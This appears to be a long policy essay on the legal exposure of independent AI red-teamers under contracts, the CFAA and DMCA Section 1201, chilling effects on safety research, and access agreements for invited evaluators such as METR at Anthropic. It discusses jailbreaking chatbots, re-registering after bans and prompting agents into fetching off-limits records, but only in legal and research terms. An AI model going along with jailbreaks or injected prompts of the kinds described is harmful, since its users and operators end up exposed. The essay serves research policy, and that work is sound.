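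Even if a university's lawyers think the developer's claim is weak, they have to consider the risks of a dispute. If the university signed the API contract itself, the developer could sue it as well as the researcher. The university might also lose access that other departments need. By comparison, refusing permission for one red-teaming project has few drawbacks for the lawyers.

The developer may not have to sue. Henderson and Lemley write that they have personally seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. They also say companies have accused researchers of breaking the rules on copying models after the researchers published results the companies disliked.

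## Anti-hacking and anti-circumvention law

A researcher whose test breaches a contract faces more legal risk if the company can also describe the test as hacking, and two federal laws might let it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, prohibits unauthorized access to computers. Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Both laws let companies sue and carry criminal penalties, which breach of contract alone does not.

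Jailbreaking a chatbot from one's own account now looks fairly safe under both laws. Opening a new account after a ban is riskier, at least under the CFAA.

### How a broken term could become a crime

The CFAA's main provision covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. The first phrase describes an outsider with no right to use the computer, and the second describes someone who is allowed to use it but gets or alters information they aren't entitled to. The law applies to nearly every computer connected to the internet, including those that run chatbots.

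The statute doesn't define "authorization", so a company could argue that its terms of service do. OpenAI, for instance, lets people use ChatGPT on condition that they don't circumvent its safeguards. On this theory, a user who tries a jailbreak has no authorization and commits a federal crime. The theory would also let the company make other uses criminal by changing its terms.

In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academic researchers challenged the theory that breaking a website's terms violates the CFAA. They planned to test hiring websites for race and sex discrimination by creating fake job seekers and job listings, which the sites' terms prohibited. They asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to declare that the First Amendment protected them from prosecution. In March 2020, Judge John Bates ruled that breaking a public website's terms isn't enough to violate the CFAA, so the research wouldn't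 be a crime under the act and he didn't need to decide the constitutional question. He reasoned that such terms give people poor notice of what is criminal, and that the opposite reading would let website owners decide what counts as a crime. The case is close to AI safety testing because the researchers planned to use false identities to test automated systems for harm. But the ruling came from a trial court and doesn't bind other courts.

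The Supreme Court went partway in the same direction in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a license plate in a police database for money. His department allowed such searches only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his reason. Under the Court's test, which it called a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", a person exceeds authorized access by going into files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. The Court warned that the government's broader reading would criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as using a pseudonym on Facebook.

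In Van Buren v. United States, the Supreme Court left open whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or whether contracts and policies can too. A company could still argue that a term barring users from part of its system makes entering that part unauthorized. It would have more trouble relying on a term that restricts what users do in a part they may enter, because Van Buren broke that kind of rule and the Court held that he had not violated the Act.

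In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the data company hiQ Labs had copied profiles that LinkedIn users had made public, and LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017. The Supreme Court sent the case back for reconsideration in light of *Van Buren*, and in April 2022 the Ninth Circuit again sided with hiQ at a preliminary stage. It held that "without authorization" probably doesn't apply to pages that anyone can read without a password. The ruling helps scrapers more than AI testers, because testing a hosted model usually requires an account.

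hiQ also lost the rest of the case. In November 2022 the trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment. The settlement also acknowledged that using fake accounts to reach password-protected pages could be a basis for CFAA liability, though a settlement sets no precedent.

### A jailbreak, a false name and a second account

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from a valid account has the company's permission to use the model, enters prompts through the same interface as other users, and receives newly generated text. The company's strongest argument is that a safety filter is also a technical barrier, but this fits poorly with *Van Buren* because the filter limits what the model will write rather than blocking access to a folder or database.

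The analysis changes if a prompt gets a chatbot to do more than produce text, such as look up its operator's customer records or run programs. A tester who tricks it into fetching another customer's file has obtained off-limits information, and it shouldn't matter that they used English instead of code. Another part of the CFAA prohibits intentionally damaging a computer by sending it commands, which could cover a prompt that makes an AI agent delete someone's files. A careful tester would plant dummy records and try to extract those.

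OpenAI has used the word "hack" for ordinary adversarial prompting. In February 2024 it told a federal court in New York that The New York Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". The newspaper had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement two months earlier, and its complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing articles almost word for word. OpenAI said producing these examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts, with deceptive prompts that broke its terms. A lawyer for the Times replied that the newspaper had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

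OpenAI made this accusation in a motion to dismiss parts of the lawsuit but did not bring a CFAA claim with it, so the judge did not have to decide whether prompting can be hacking. In April 2025 he let most of the newspaper's case continue. By October 30, 2026, the case had reached summary judgment, the stage at which a judge decides what can be settled without a trial, according to the Association of Research Libraries (ARL, 2026). The accusation has produced no ruling on prompting, but it shows how a company might describe a red team whose results it dislikes.

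Giving a false identity is also fairly safe if anyone may open the account. An adult who registers as a fifteen-year-old to test a chatbot's protections for teenagers does roughly what the *Sandvig* researchers planned. The false birth date doesn't expand the adult's access and may well restrict it. The risk rises where access depends on who the user is. Someone who lied to get the looser limits reserved for approved security professionals would be gaining access that the public doesn't have. Borrowing another person's login or submitting a forged identity document would be riskier still.

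Returning after a ban carries the most legal risk of the three. The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power ran a website that gathered a person's social media accounts in one place, and it entered Facebook with its users' permission. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet address, but Power switched addresses and carried on. The court said that breaking terms of use isn't enough by itself to violate the CFAA, but it held that Power's access was "without authorization" once Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission. In 2022 a trial judge in California reached a similar result against BrandTotal, an advertising-data company that had used fake or purchased accounts to reach password-protected Facebook pages after Meta cut it off.

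A banned red-teamer who signs up again under another name is in a similar position. They could argue that the service is open to the public, and that an automated notice closing one account doesn't bar its owner from returning. This argument would be stronger after a suspension alone than after a lawyer's letter, and weaker where the company's policy forbids banned users to return, as Anthropic's does. Asking a colleague to run the remaining prompts may not help, because the *Power Ventures* court said that enlisting a third party doesn't excuse access after permission is revoked.

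Courts are still deciding how these rules apply to AI. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly briefing on security research law, reports that the Ninth Circuit has taken up the CFAA in connection with AI agents. Testers who let an agent operate their accounts may want to check the current state of the law.

### The Justice Department's policy and its limits

The Justice Department's May 2022 policy against charging good-faith security research also says that breaching a public website's terms isn't enough for a federal charge, even if the person isn't doing research. Its examples include creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental websites, which is almost exactly the plan in *Sandvig*. But if the owner has expressly withdrawn permission, for instance in a written cease-and-desist message that the person received and understood, the department treats later access as unauthorized. A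 banned tester would then have to show that the work was good-faith security research.

That could be difficult, because the policy doesn't clearly cover AI research that isn't about security, such as a study of whether a chatbot gives women worse medical advice than men. Researchers with a valid account can still rely on the department's statement about terms of service, so the gap matters more for researchers whom the company has banned.

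A defendant can't enforce the policy in court, and the department can change it without asking Congress. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

A company that sues under the CFAA must usually show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. *Van Buren* described the relevant losses as technological harms, such as corrupted files. Judge Breyer dismissed X's CFAA claim against the Center for Countering Digital Hate because X hadn't alleged the right kind of loss. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had violated the CFAA in a case brought by the airline Ryanair, but the judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair hadn't proved $5,000 of loss.

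A few thousand prompts rarely damage a system, but the CFAA also counts the reasonable cost of responding to an offense. The cost of having a few engineers investigate a suspected attack could reach the $5,000 threshold within days. The company would still have to prove that the access was unauthorized, which protects a banned user less than someone with a valid account.

States have their own computer-crime laws, which neither *Van Buren* nor the federal policy controls. California's is the most relevant, since OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. It covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and "without permission" takes, copies or uses data, and a company can sue under it without showing $5,000 of loss. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that a person allowed to take certain data doesn't break this law by using a method the terms forbid. The ruling should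 protect a tester who collects ordinary answers with a script. It is less clear that it protects a jailbreaker, because the company would argue that the user had no permission to take the dangerous answer.

### Section 1201 and the locks on AI systems

Section 1201 comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), which Congress passed partly out of fear that digital copying would make piracy easy. The section generally prohibits "circumventing" a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Circumventing includes decrypting the work or otherwise avoiding, removing or disabling the measure without the copyright owner's authority. Breaking the encryption on a film disc, the usual example, can be illegal even if the person then uses the film lawfully.

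A company can claim between $200 and $2,500 in damages for each act of circumvention without proving its losses. If a court treated each of the ten thousand prompts in the self-harm study as a separate act, the university would owe $2 million to $25 million. That outcome is very unlikely, but a university lawyer would consider the risk. Criminal penalties apply only to people who act willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, which excludes most academic work.

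There must also be a copyrighted work behind the lock. Model weights may not qualify, but the software that runs the model usually does.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on circumvention, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Petitioners must show that the ban is hurting lawful uses of a particular class of works, or probably will within three years. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the Librarian can't grant exemptions from the separate rules against trafficking in circumvention tools. A researcher with an exemption could therefore circumvent an access control lawfully but still break the law by distributing the program used to do it.

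Anti-circumvention law already has an exemption for good-faith security research, and the Justice Department's definition of such research closely follows it. The exemption could cover some AI testing, such as testing for a flaw that exposes private data or physically endangers users. It is much less likely to cover a test for racial bias.

### The 2024 decision on AI research

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption from Section 1201 that would let researchers expose bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council (a group of security companies) and other supporters argued for a broader version covering "trustworthiness" research, which includes work on discrimination and other harmful output. HackerOne and academic researchers also supported an exemption. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote in favor of protecting such research. The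 department's letter concerned Section 1201 and didn't extend the department's CFAA policy to research on bias.

Technology, streaming and news industry groups, including the Motion Picture Association and the App Association, opposed the request, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hacking Exemption Strongly Opposed by Tech, Publishing Groups* (2024). They warned of piracy and more cyberattacks. Their more effective objection was that supporters "do not identify what technological protection measures", if any, exist on generative AI models, as quoted in IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI*. They also called the record "sparse" and "undeveloped".

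At an April 2024 hearing, Copyright Office staff began by asking supporters of the proposed exemption which copyrighted works they had in mind, which locks protected those works, and how the research would circumvent the locks (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4*, 2024). These questions are hard to answer for a chatbot. A film disc contains an encrypted film, but a tester who jailbreaks a chatbot isn't trying to open a copy of its software.

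In October 2024 the Register recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed that advice. The Register's main reason was that the harms the researchers described came from the platforms' control over accounts, not from Section 1201. Even with an exemption, a company could still ban a red-teamer. Suzanne Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, said that an exemption "would not ... resolve or ameliorate" the problems in the petition, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

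The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the federal telecommunications agency that the Register must consult, disagreed and supported an exemption. The Register's reasoning seems right on the statutory question, which is whether the ban itself is harming lawful uses. An exemption would still remove one threat that a company's lawyers could put in a letter to a red-teamer, even if the Section 1201 claim is weak, and it would do companies little harm if the law didn't apply anyway.

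The Register also found that several common research techniques don't circumvent a lock. These include using prompts to get past a model's guardrails and opening a new account after a ban, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *a partial win for ai red teaming from the copyright office*, which called the reasons for the denial "actually good news". An ordinary reading of the statute supports the finding, because the user enters prompts through the model's normal input and opens the new account through the normal sign-up page, without decrypting or disabling anything.

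Returning under a new account after a ban probably doesn't violate Section 1201, but after *Power Ventures* it might still violate the CFAA. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told Security Magazine that good-faith researchers could now use these techniques "without fear of reprisal under DMCA". He was right to limit this claim to the DMCA, but it is still slightly overstated because the Register's analysis, though probably persuasive in court, doesn't bind a judge.

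The finding also doesn't cover everything a tester might do. Suppose researchers break the encryption on an AI model in a phone app to study it on their own computer. That looks much more like the film disc. The existing exemption might protect them if they were looking for a security flaw. If they were looking for bias, they would have to argue that nothing behind the encryption was copyrightable, which is a weak position if the file includes the app's own software.

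The Register said the denial wasn't a judgment on the value of the research. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) suggests that Congress could address such policy concerns through permanent exemptions, and adds that unsuccessful petitioners can try again in the next round with more evidence.

### The round now under way

Petitions for that next round were due on August 24, 2026. On October 28 the Copyright Office announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which opponents had challenged with new evidence. The security research exemption should therefore remain in force until October 2030. The planned recommendation also covers the exemptions that let academic researchers break locks on books and films to analyze them in bulk. These exemptions could help a team build a collection of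 texts to check whether a chatbot reproduces them, but they don't override the chatbot's terms.

It's unclear whether anyone asked again for an AI research exemption. The Copyright Office received 25 petitions for new or broader exemptions and grouped them into ten classes, according to Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*. The classes Gayed describes cover captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair, including medical device repair. AI research isn't among them, but Gayed doesn't describe all ten.

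Supporters may have had little reason to file a new petition, because under the 2024 decision their most common methods already fell outside Section 1201. A new petition would need evidence of research that Section 1201 itself was blocking, such as work on encrypted models inside devices. If one of the ten classes covers AI research, its supporters have until December 7, 2026, to submit their evidence. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and final replies are due on March 22, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). If none of the classes covers it, the next opportunity to petition should come in about 2029.

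## How fear of enforcement changes research

AI companies have rarely, if ever, sued safety testers, and jailbreaking a model from a valid account is probably not hacking. But the threat of enforcement can still lead people to drop, narrow or hide their work, which lawyers and researchers call a *chilling effect*.

Suppose the lead researcher on the self-harm study uses the same account for three other projects. A suspension would stop all four, so even a small risk is a reason for caution. The researcher might drop the study or ask milder questions about dieting. They might test a downloaded Llama model instead of the chatbot that teenagers use. If they do test the chatbot, they might show the worst transcripts only to friends at other universities, or soften the paper because a student on the team wants a job at the company that makes the chatbot.

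Decisions to drop a study or soften its conclusions are hard to detect afterwards, because the first leaves no paper and the second looks like a mild finding. Most of the evidence therefore comes from asking researchers what they did and why.

### What AI researchers have said

The main evidence on AI comes from Longpre and colleagues, who talked informally among themselves and with others who evaluate and red-team models. They sorted what they heard into six themes:

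- Fear of suspension discourages research. Many researchers wait to see what happens to whoever goes first, then keep to what that person did.
- Uncertainty discourages disclosure. Some researchers share findings only with a small group, such as close personal contacts, so others can't reproduce the work and the public may hear about a flaw late.
- Researchers have an incentive to study less important risks. They may choose harmless prompt attacks over dangerous ones, or test text instead of images or a model's use of tools.
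- Connections matter. Researchers had a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped them get into its access programs, while some outsiders never heard back.
- Norms are unclear. Researchers disagree about whether to warn a company before publishing, and about what kinds of red teaming are acceptable.
- Researchers have to choose between open and closed models. Closed ones have millions of users, but open ones allow the deeper access that rigorous work often needs.

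Fear of enforcement explains only some of these problems. Favoritism and limited access would remain even if every company promised never to suspend a researcher. Llama's popularity among researchers is also an unreliable measure of fear, because downloaded models have other advantages.

The themes were reported without numbers by people campaigning for legal protection. They warn that their sample is skewed because it leaves out people who chose not to do safety research, lacked access, or were too worried about legal liability to start. The sample therefore probably understates how many people gave up. It could also overstate how often testers run into trouble, if those with bad experiences were more eager to talk.

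Longpre said in his 2024 talk that researchers without connections to elite laboratories feared losing their accounts, and perhaps their chances of a job at the companies. This fear pushes researchers to hold back. He also described academics rushing to post flaws on Twitter before somebody else did, so academic competition can also lead researchers to publish too fast.

In March 2024 many of the same researchers published an open letter asking AI companies for protection against lawsuits and suspensions. More than 350 people signed it, according to Stanford HAI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's announcement describes them as experienced researchers, practitioners and advocates. The signatures show that the concern went well beyond the paper's 23 authors, but not how many signers had dropped or changed a study. People who had never tested a model could sign because they agreed with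 the letter, and people afraid of annoying a company had a reason not to sign.

Later work adds only a little evidence. Stanford HAI's 2025 brief repeats the concern, but it comes from the same group, so it isn't independent confirmation. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that developers have targeted AI researchers over their work and that some researchers were told to redact parts of their findings. These reports are stronger evidence than a general worry, but the paper doesn't give the number of cases.

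Invited evaluators may feel a similar pressure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that legal protection could make them less likely to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier arguments that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. Both arguments are plausible, but neither paper measures the effect. Nobody seems to have published a survey of a broad group of AI testers about which studies they abandoned and why.

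### Researchers who studied X and Facebook

Better data exist for social media research than for AI testing. In September 2023, two months after X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers at Reuters' request. They reported 30 canceled studies of X, 47 that had stalled, 27 that had moved to another platform and 47 that were continuing, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's X restructuring curtails disinformation research, spurs legal fears*. One of the stalled studies concerned child safety.

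That makes 104 affected studies. By coincidence, 104 respondents, or 62 percent, also said they worried about possible legal action over their findings or use of data. Samuel (2025), in *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action*, writes that most of the researchers cited fear of being sued. But Reuters reported that a majority of respondents blamed changes to X's API, so the lawsuit may not have been the main cause. X had told researchers in February 2023 that it would end their free access, and its new prices ran up to $42,000 a month.

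Some researchers had both legal and scientific reasons for changing their work. One, who was studying how people on X discuss rape, moved the study to another platform because of legal risk and doubts about whether data collected without the API would be scientifically valid. The survey can't show whether the legal risk alone would have led to the move. The coalition also recruited respondents by email from its own members and academic mailing lists, so people with a canceled project may have been more likely to answer.

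In the coalition's 2025 survey of 91 technology researchers, which Samuel describes, nearly nine in ten named funding as their biggest challenge, while six in ten struggled to get basic data. A survey of AI testers would likewise need to separate fear of enforcement from cost, since a team may abandon a test of ten thousand prompts simply because it can't pay for them.

Facebook's dispute with New York University shows what can happen when a company enforces its rules against researchers. The university's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook demanded in 2020 that the researchers stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, saying that the project broke its rules on collecting data and put users' privacy at risk. The researchers also lost access to Facebook's own tools for studying ads and misinformation.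 AI testers similarly fear that a dispute over one project will stop their other work. However, this single case isn't enough to tell how many other teams the dispute discouraged.

### Legal threats against security researchers

Security researchers have argued about chilling effects for much longer than AI researchers have. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, point out that the well-known legal cases are only anecdotes, which leaves room for skeptics. *Research Threats*, a catalog kept by the project disclose.io, has the same limitation because it lists individual cases, which show that the danger exists but not how common it is. One entry describes a programmer who found a flaw while analyzing software for a customer and whom a court later fined 3,000 euros.

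The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys reports of software flaws from researchers and passes them to the vendors, gives a total number of disclosures to compare with such cases. Sabens (2019), in *Of ISOs and Attorneys*, writes that ZDI went many years and made about 3,500 disclosures without a lawsuit or legal threat. Then one vendor contacted its legal department. On that record, legal threats are very rare, but ZDI is an established intermediary with its own lawyers, and a vendor might treat a graduate student differently.

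Surveys suggest researchers are more worried than ZDI's record justifies. In a 2016 survey by the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, six in ten security researchers cited possible legal trouble as a concern about reporting flaws privately to the vendor. Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation* reports that the agency still concluded that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se", though it could change how researchers disclosed a flaw. A researcher who fears a company might avoid contacting it, which leaves the company less time to fix the problem before others learn of it.

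Some researchers disclose their findings through intermediaries and others never publish, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*. In interviews that Lawfare describes, researchers doubted that recent improvements would last, since many rest on informal decisions or nonbinding guidance, such as the Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research.

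The most recent survey, *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), covered 90 security researchers and 22 journalists over the winter of 2025–26. Forty-four percent said that fear of threats had affected their work, including some who had never received one. Among those who had received a legal threat, 63 percent did not retract or change anything, so presumably more than a third did. One researcher said they had delayed publication because their company "didn't want to deal with legal intimidation", and another had stopped putting their name on anything.

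This survey has limits. The organizers advertised it on social media and their own sites, so people with relevant experiences may have been more likely to respond. The 44 percent figure includes fear of criminals as well as fear of legal action. The survey also gives two figures for the share of respondents who had received legal threats, half and 69 percent. The higher figure may include threats against employers.

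Its most encouraging result, the 63 percent, covers people who had already done the research. By the time they receive a threat, they have put in months of work and may have support from an employer or a lawyer. Someone still choosing a topic can avoid the problem by picking a different topic.

### The research that went ahead

A skeptic could fairly say that AI companies' terms don't seem to have stopped much research. Longpre and colleagues cite well over a dozen papers on getting past models' safeguards, several by members of their own group. They also report that enforcement at OpenAI was often lax.

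Outsiders also do plenty of testing on other subjects. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 248 evaluation sources published after models' release, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They scored each report from 0 to 3 for detail on subjects such as bias, harmful content and privacy. Outsiders averaged 2.64, while developers' own release reports averaged 0.77. American models received the most outside attention, probably because they are popular. This attention suggests that restrictive terms have not frightened most researchers away from the leading companies.

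The study by Reuel and colleagues rules out the strongest claim about license terms and usage policies, that they have shut down independent evaluation. But much of the research it counted, such as estimating a model's carbon emissions or comparing its accuracy in two languages, doesn't require getting past a safeguard. The study also left out subjects such as biological weapons, where a tester is much more likely to break a usage policy.

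A count of published papers leaves out studies that nobody began, so it can rise even while fear of enforcement prevents many studies. Suppose outsiders publish 100 jailbreak papers one year and 200 the next. The second year's count would be 200 whether fear had stopped no papers that year or another 200.

The total number of papers can also hide a change in what researchers study. It stays the same if ten teams switch from testing how an image model handles sexual abuse to testing whether a chatbot will write insults.

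Lax enforcement doesn't remove the fear of losing an account. If a company closed one in fifty of the accounts used for red teaming, most testers would notice no enforcement, but a student whose thesis depends on their account might reasonably find a 2 percent risk too high. A professor with research funds and friends at the company could more easily take that risk. The field would then lose mainly the studies that researchers in less secure positions would have done, which may cover different languages and harms.

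Some deterrence is harmless or even useful. Little is lost if one team drops a study that another team then completes, and a rule that discourages careless people from producing weapons instructions serves its purpose. Measuring deterrence well would require knowing which studies were dropped as well as how many.

### How to measure the missing studies

One way to estimate a safe harbor's effect is to compare research on a developer before and after it adopts one, using a similar developer without one as a control. The comparison would count independent papers that test a hosted model for behavior its usage policy forbids. Suppose such papers about developer A rise from 40 in the year before its safe harbor to 80 in the year after, while those about developer B, which has no safe harbor, rise by half, from 30 to 45. Without the safe harbor, papers about A might also have risen by half, to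 60, so the estimated effect is 20 additional papers.

Researchers could test that estimate by making the same comparison for papers on coding ability. That research needs no safe harbor, so the promise shouldn't affect it. If papers on A's coding ability also doubled while those on B's grew by half, the more likely explanation is that A's model became more popular. Researchers would also need to check whether testers had moved from B to A, which would lower B's figure and make the safe harbor look more effective than it was.

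One possible starting date for measuring the effect is early 2024, when OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some model-safety research after seeing a draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal. But the wording left the scope unclear, so a small effect might only mean that researchers didn't trust it. Policies also vary widely between companies. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64 percent had a channel for reporting flaws, while only 18 percent explicitly recognized flaws specific to AI. But most of these vendors probably attract too few outside papers for a useful comparison, and a company that adopts a safe harbor may offer free research access at the same time.

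Publication counts would still reveal little about why a particular study never happened. Finding out would require recording researchers' plans before a lawyer or supervisor has seen them, then checking a year later what became of each one. The sample should include people who don't currently test AI models, since some of them may have been put off. Ithaka S+R's *Monitoring State and Federal Policy Impacts on Research Practices* shows the value of a broad sample. Of 4,003 US researchers in many fields, 20 percent had avoided topics because of state laws, and the share was 29 percent in states that restrict work on "divisive concepts" or similar subjects. An AI survey could similarly compare researchers who depend on company accounts with those who mostly use downloaded models.

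An experiment would give clearer evidence of whether fear of enforcement changes research. A developer could send a written promise of protection from enforcement to a randomly chosen half of the researchers who apply for one, then compare what the two groups test and publish. Most companies may not want to run an experiment that could produce more criticism of their products. A cheaper version would show researchers the same proposed study under different usage terms and ask whether they would go ahead, although people don't always do what they say they would.

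Gamero-Garrido and colleagues used a method that needs less cooperation. They asked software vendors for permission to test their products. Researchers could ask every major AI developer for permission to run the self-harm study, and record which agree, refuse or never answer.

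## Agreements with invited evaluators

An evaluator who tests with the developer's permission has much less reason to fear a suspension or a lawsuit. Suppose the chatbot's developer invites the university team to run its self-harm study on the next model before release. Their evaluation agreement can permit the scripts, simulated teenagers and jailbreaks that the standard terms forbid. In return, the developer may insist on deciding what the team tests, how long the team has and how much it publishes.

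The agreement can also give evaluators things that no ordinary account offers, such as an unreleased model, free usage credits or a version with the filters switched off. With the filters off, evaluators could measure how often the model itself fails, which a test of the filtered product can't show. Evaluators sometimes get a *helpful-only* model, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse. Testing it shows roughly what an attacker could get by defeating every safeguard.

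A confidentiality clause may cover the model, the developer's documents and even the evaluation team's own results, in which case the team needs permission to publish. A right to review the paper first is milder if the developer may only correct mistakes or remove trade secrets, but not if it may block publication. The agreement may also limit the tests to text even if the product has a voice mode. A short deadline can be just as restrictive, because a team that gets the model five days before launch has little time to find out why the model failed a test. Even without a clause allowing it, the developer can decline to invite the team again.

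### From commissioned tests to a desk in the office

When OpenAI announced its red-teaming network in 2023, it said that members could still publish their own research, but that non-disclosure agreements often covered the network's projects. Its separate Researcher Access Program gives approved researchers API credits, but the usage policy still applies, so a recipient who jailbreaks the model takes the same risk as any other account holder.

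The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, says outside assessors can confirm a company's own results, add an independent method, or supply expertise the company lacks. They can help at both stages of a typical risk assessment, first in assessing what a model can do and then in assessing whether its safeguards work. But the Forum recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate", which in practice leaves the decision to the company. All three uses support the company's own assessment, so they don't easily accommodate questions the company hasn't thought to ask.

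In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported giving evaluators employee-like access, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the nonprofit METR had started work on this basis. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

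EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received Anthropic equipment, workspace and internal tools. METR is allowed to publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it has the final say on whether a passage falls into one of them.

### How much access evaluators usually get

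Most invited evaluators get much less than this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, published in January 2026, reports that evaluators often can't verify what the company tells them and usually have days instead of weeks to run their tests. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

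The paper treats model access, information and time separately, because an evaluator can have plenty of one and little of another. It divides model access into three kinds:

- *Black-box* access means sending prompts and reading the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each piece of text.
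- *White-box* access opens up the whole model and lets the evaluator fine-tune it.

Log-probabilities are especially useful for measuring rare failures. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a team that sends the prompt 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the team could calculate the probability of that answer directly.

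The paper combines model access and information into three levels and matches them to terms in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

| Level | Model access | Information | When it might suit | Matching term in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model | "best practice" |
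| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in abilities | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result | "more innovative" |

The matching is the paper's own interpretation. If it is correct, a company could meet "best practice" by letting evaluators send prompts and giving them very little other information.

Deeper access also poses risks for the company. Evaluators can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and someone who works with several companies might unintentionally carry know-how between them. Longer tests can delay a release. The paper suggests borrowing precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, access logs and rooms where visitors read documents on site. These would address many of the security concerns, but a company in a hurry to launch may still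 not want to wait for longer tests.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is a good test of how much an invited evaluator can learn and how much it can share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change came from AI helping with the research. Such a speedup is a concern because AI that helps build better AI could improve faster than people can learn to control it.

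The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment of Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (units of model usage), which it used mostly to analyze data.

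Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. In the January taxonomy's terms, METR had far more information and time than most evaluators but no direct access to the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the estimate is rough. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent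 of the acceleration.

METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani report that METR also said the public report understated the acceleration. Nobody with an ordinary Claude account could have found this out by prompting the model.

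### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the removed information was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify. He defended them by saying that the material had commercial value and that rivals could use it to speed up their research.

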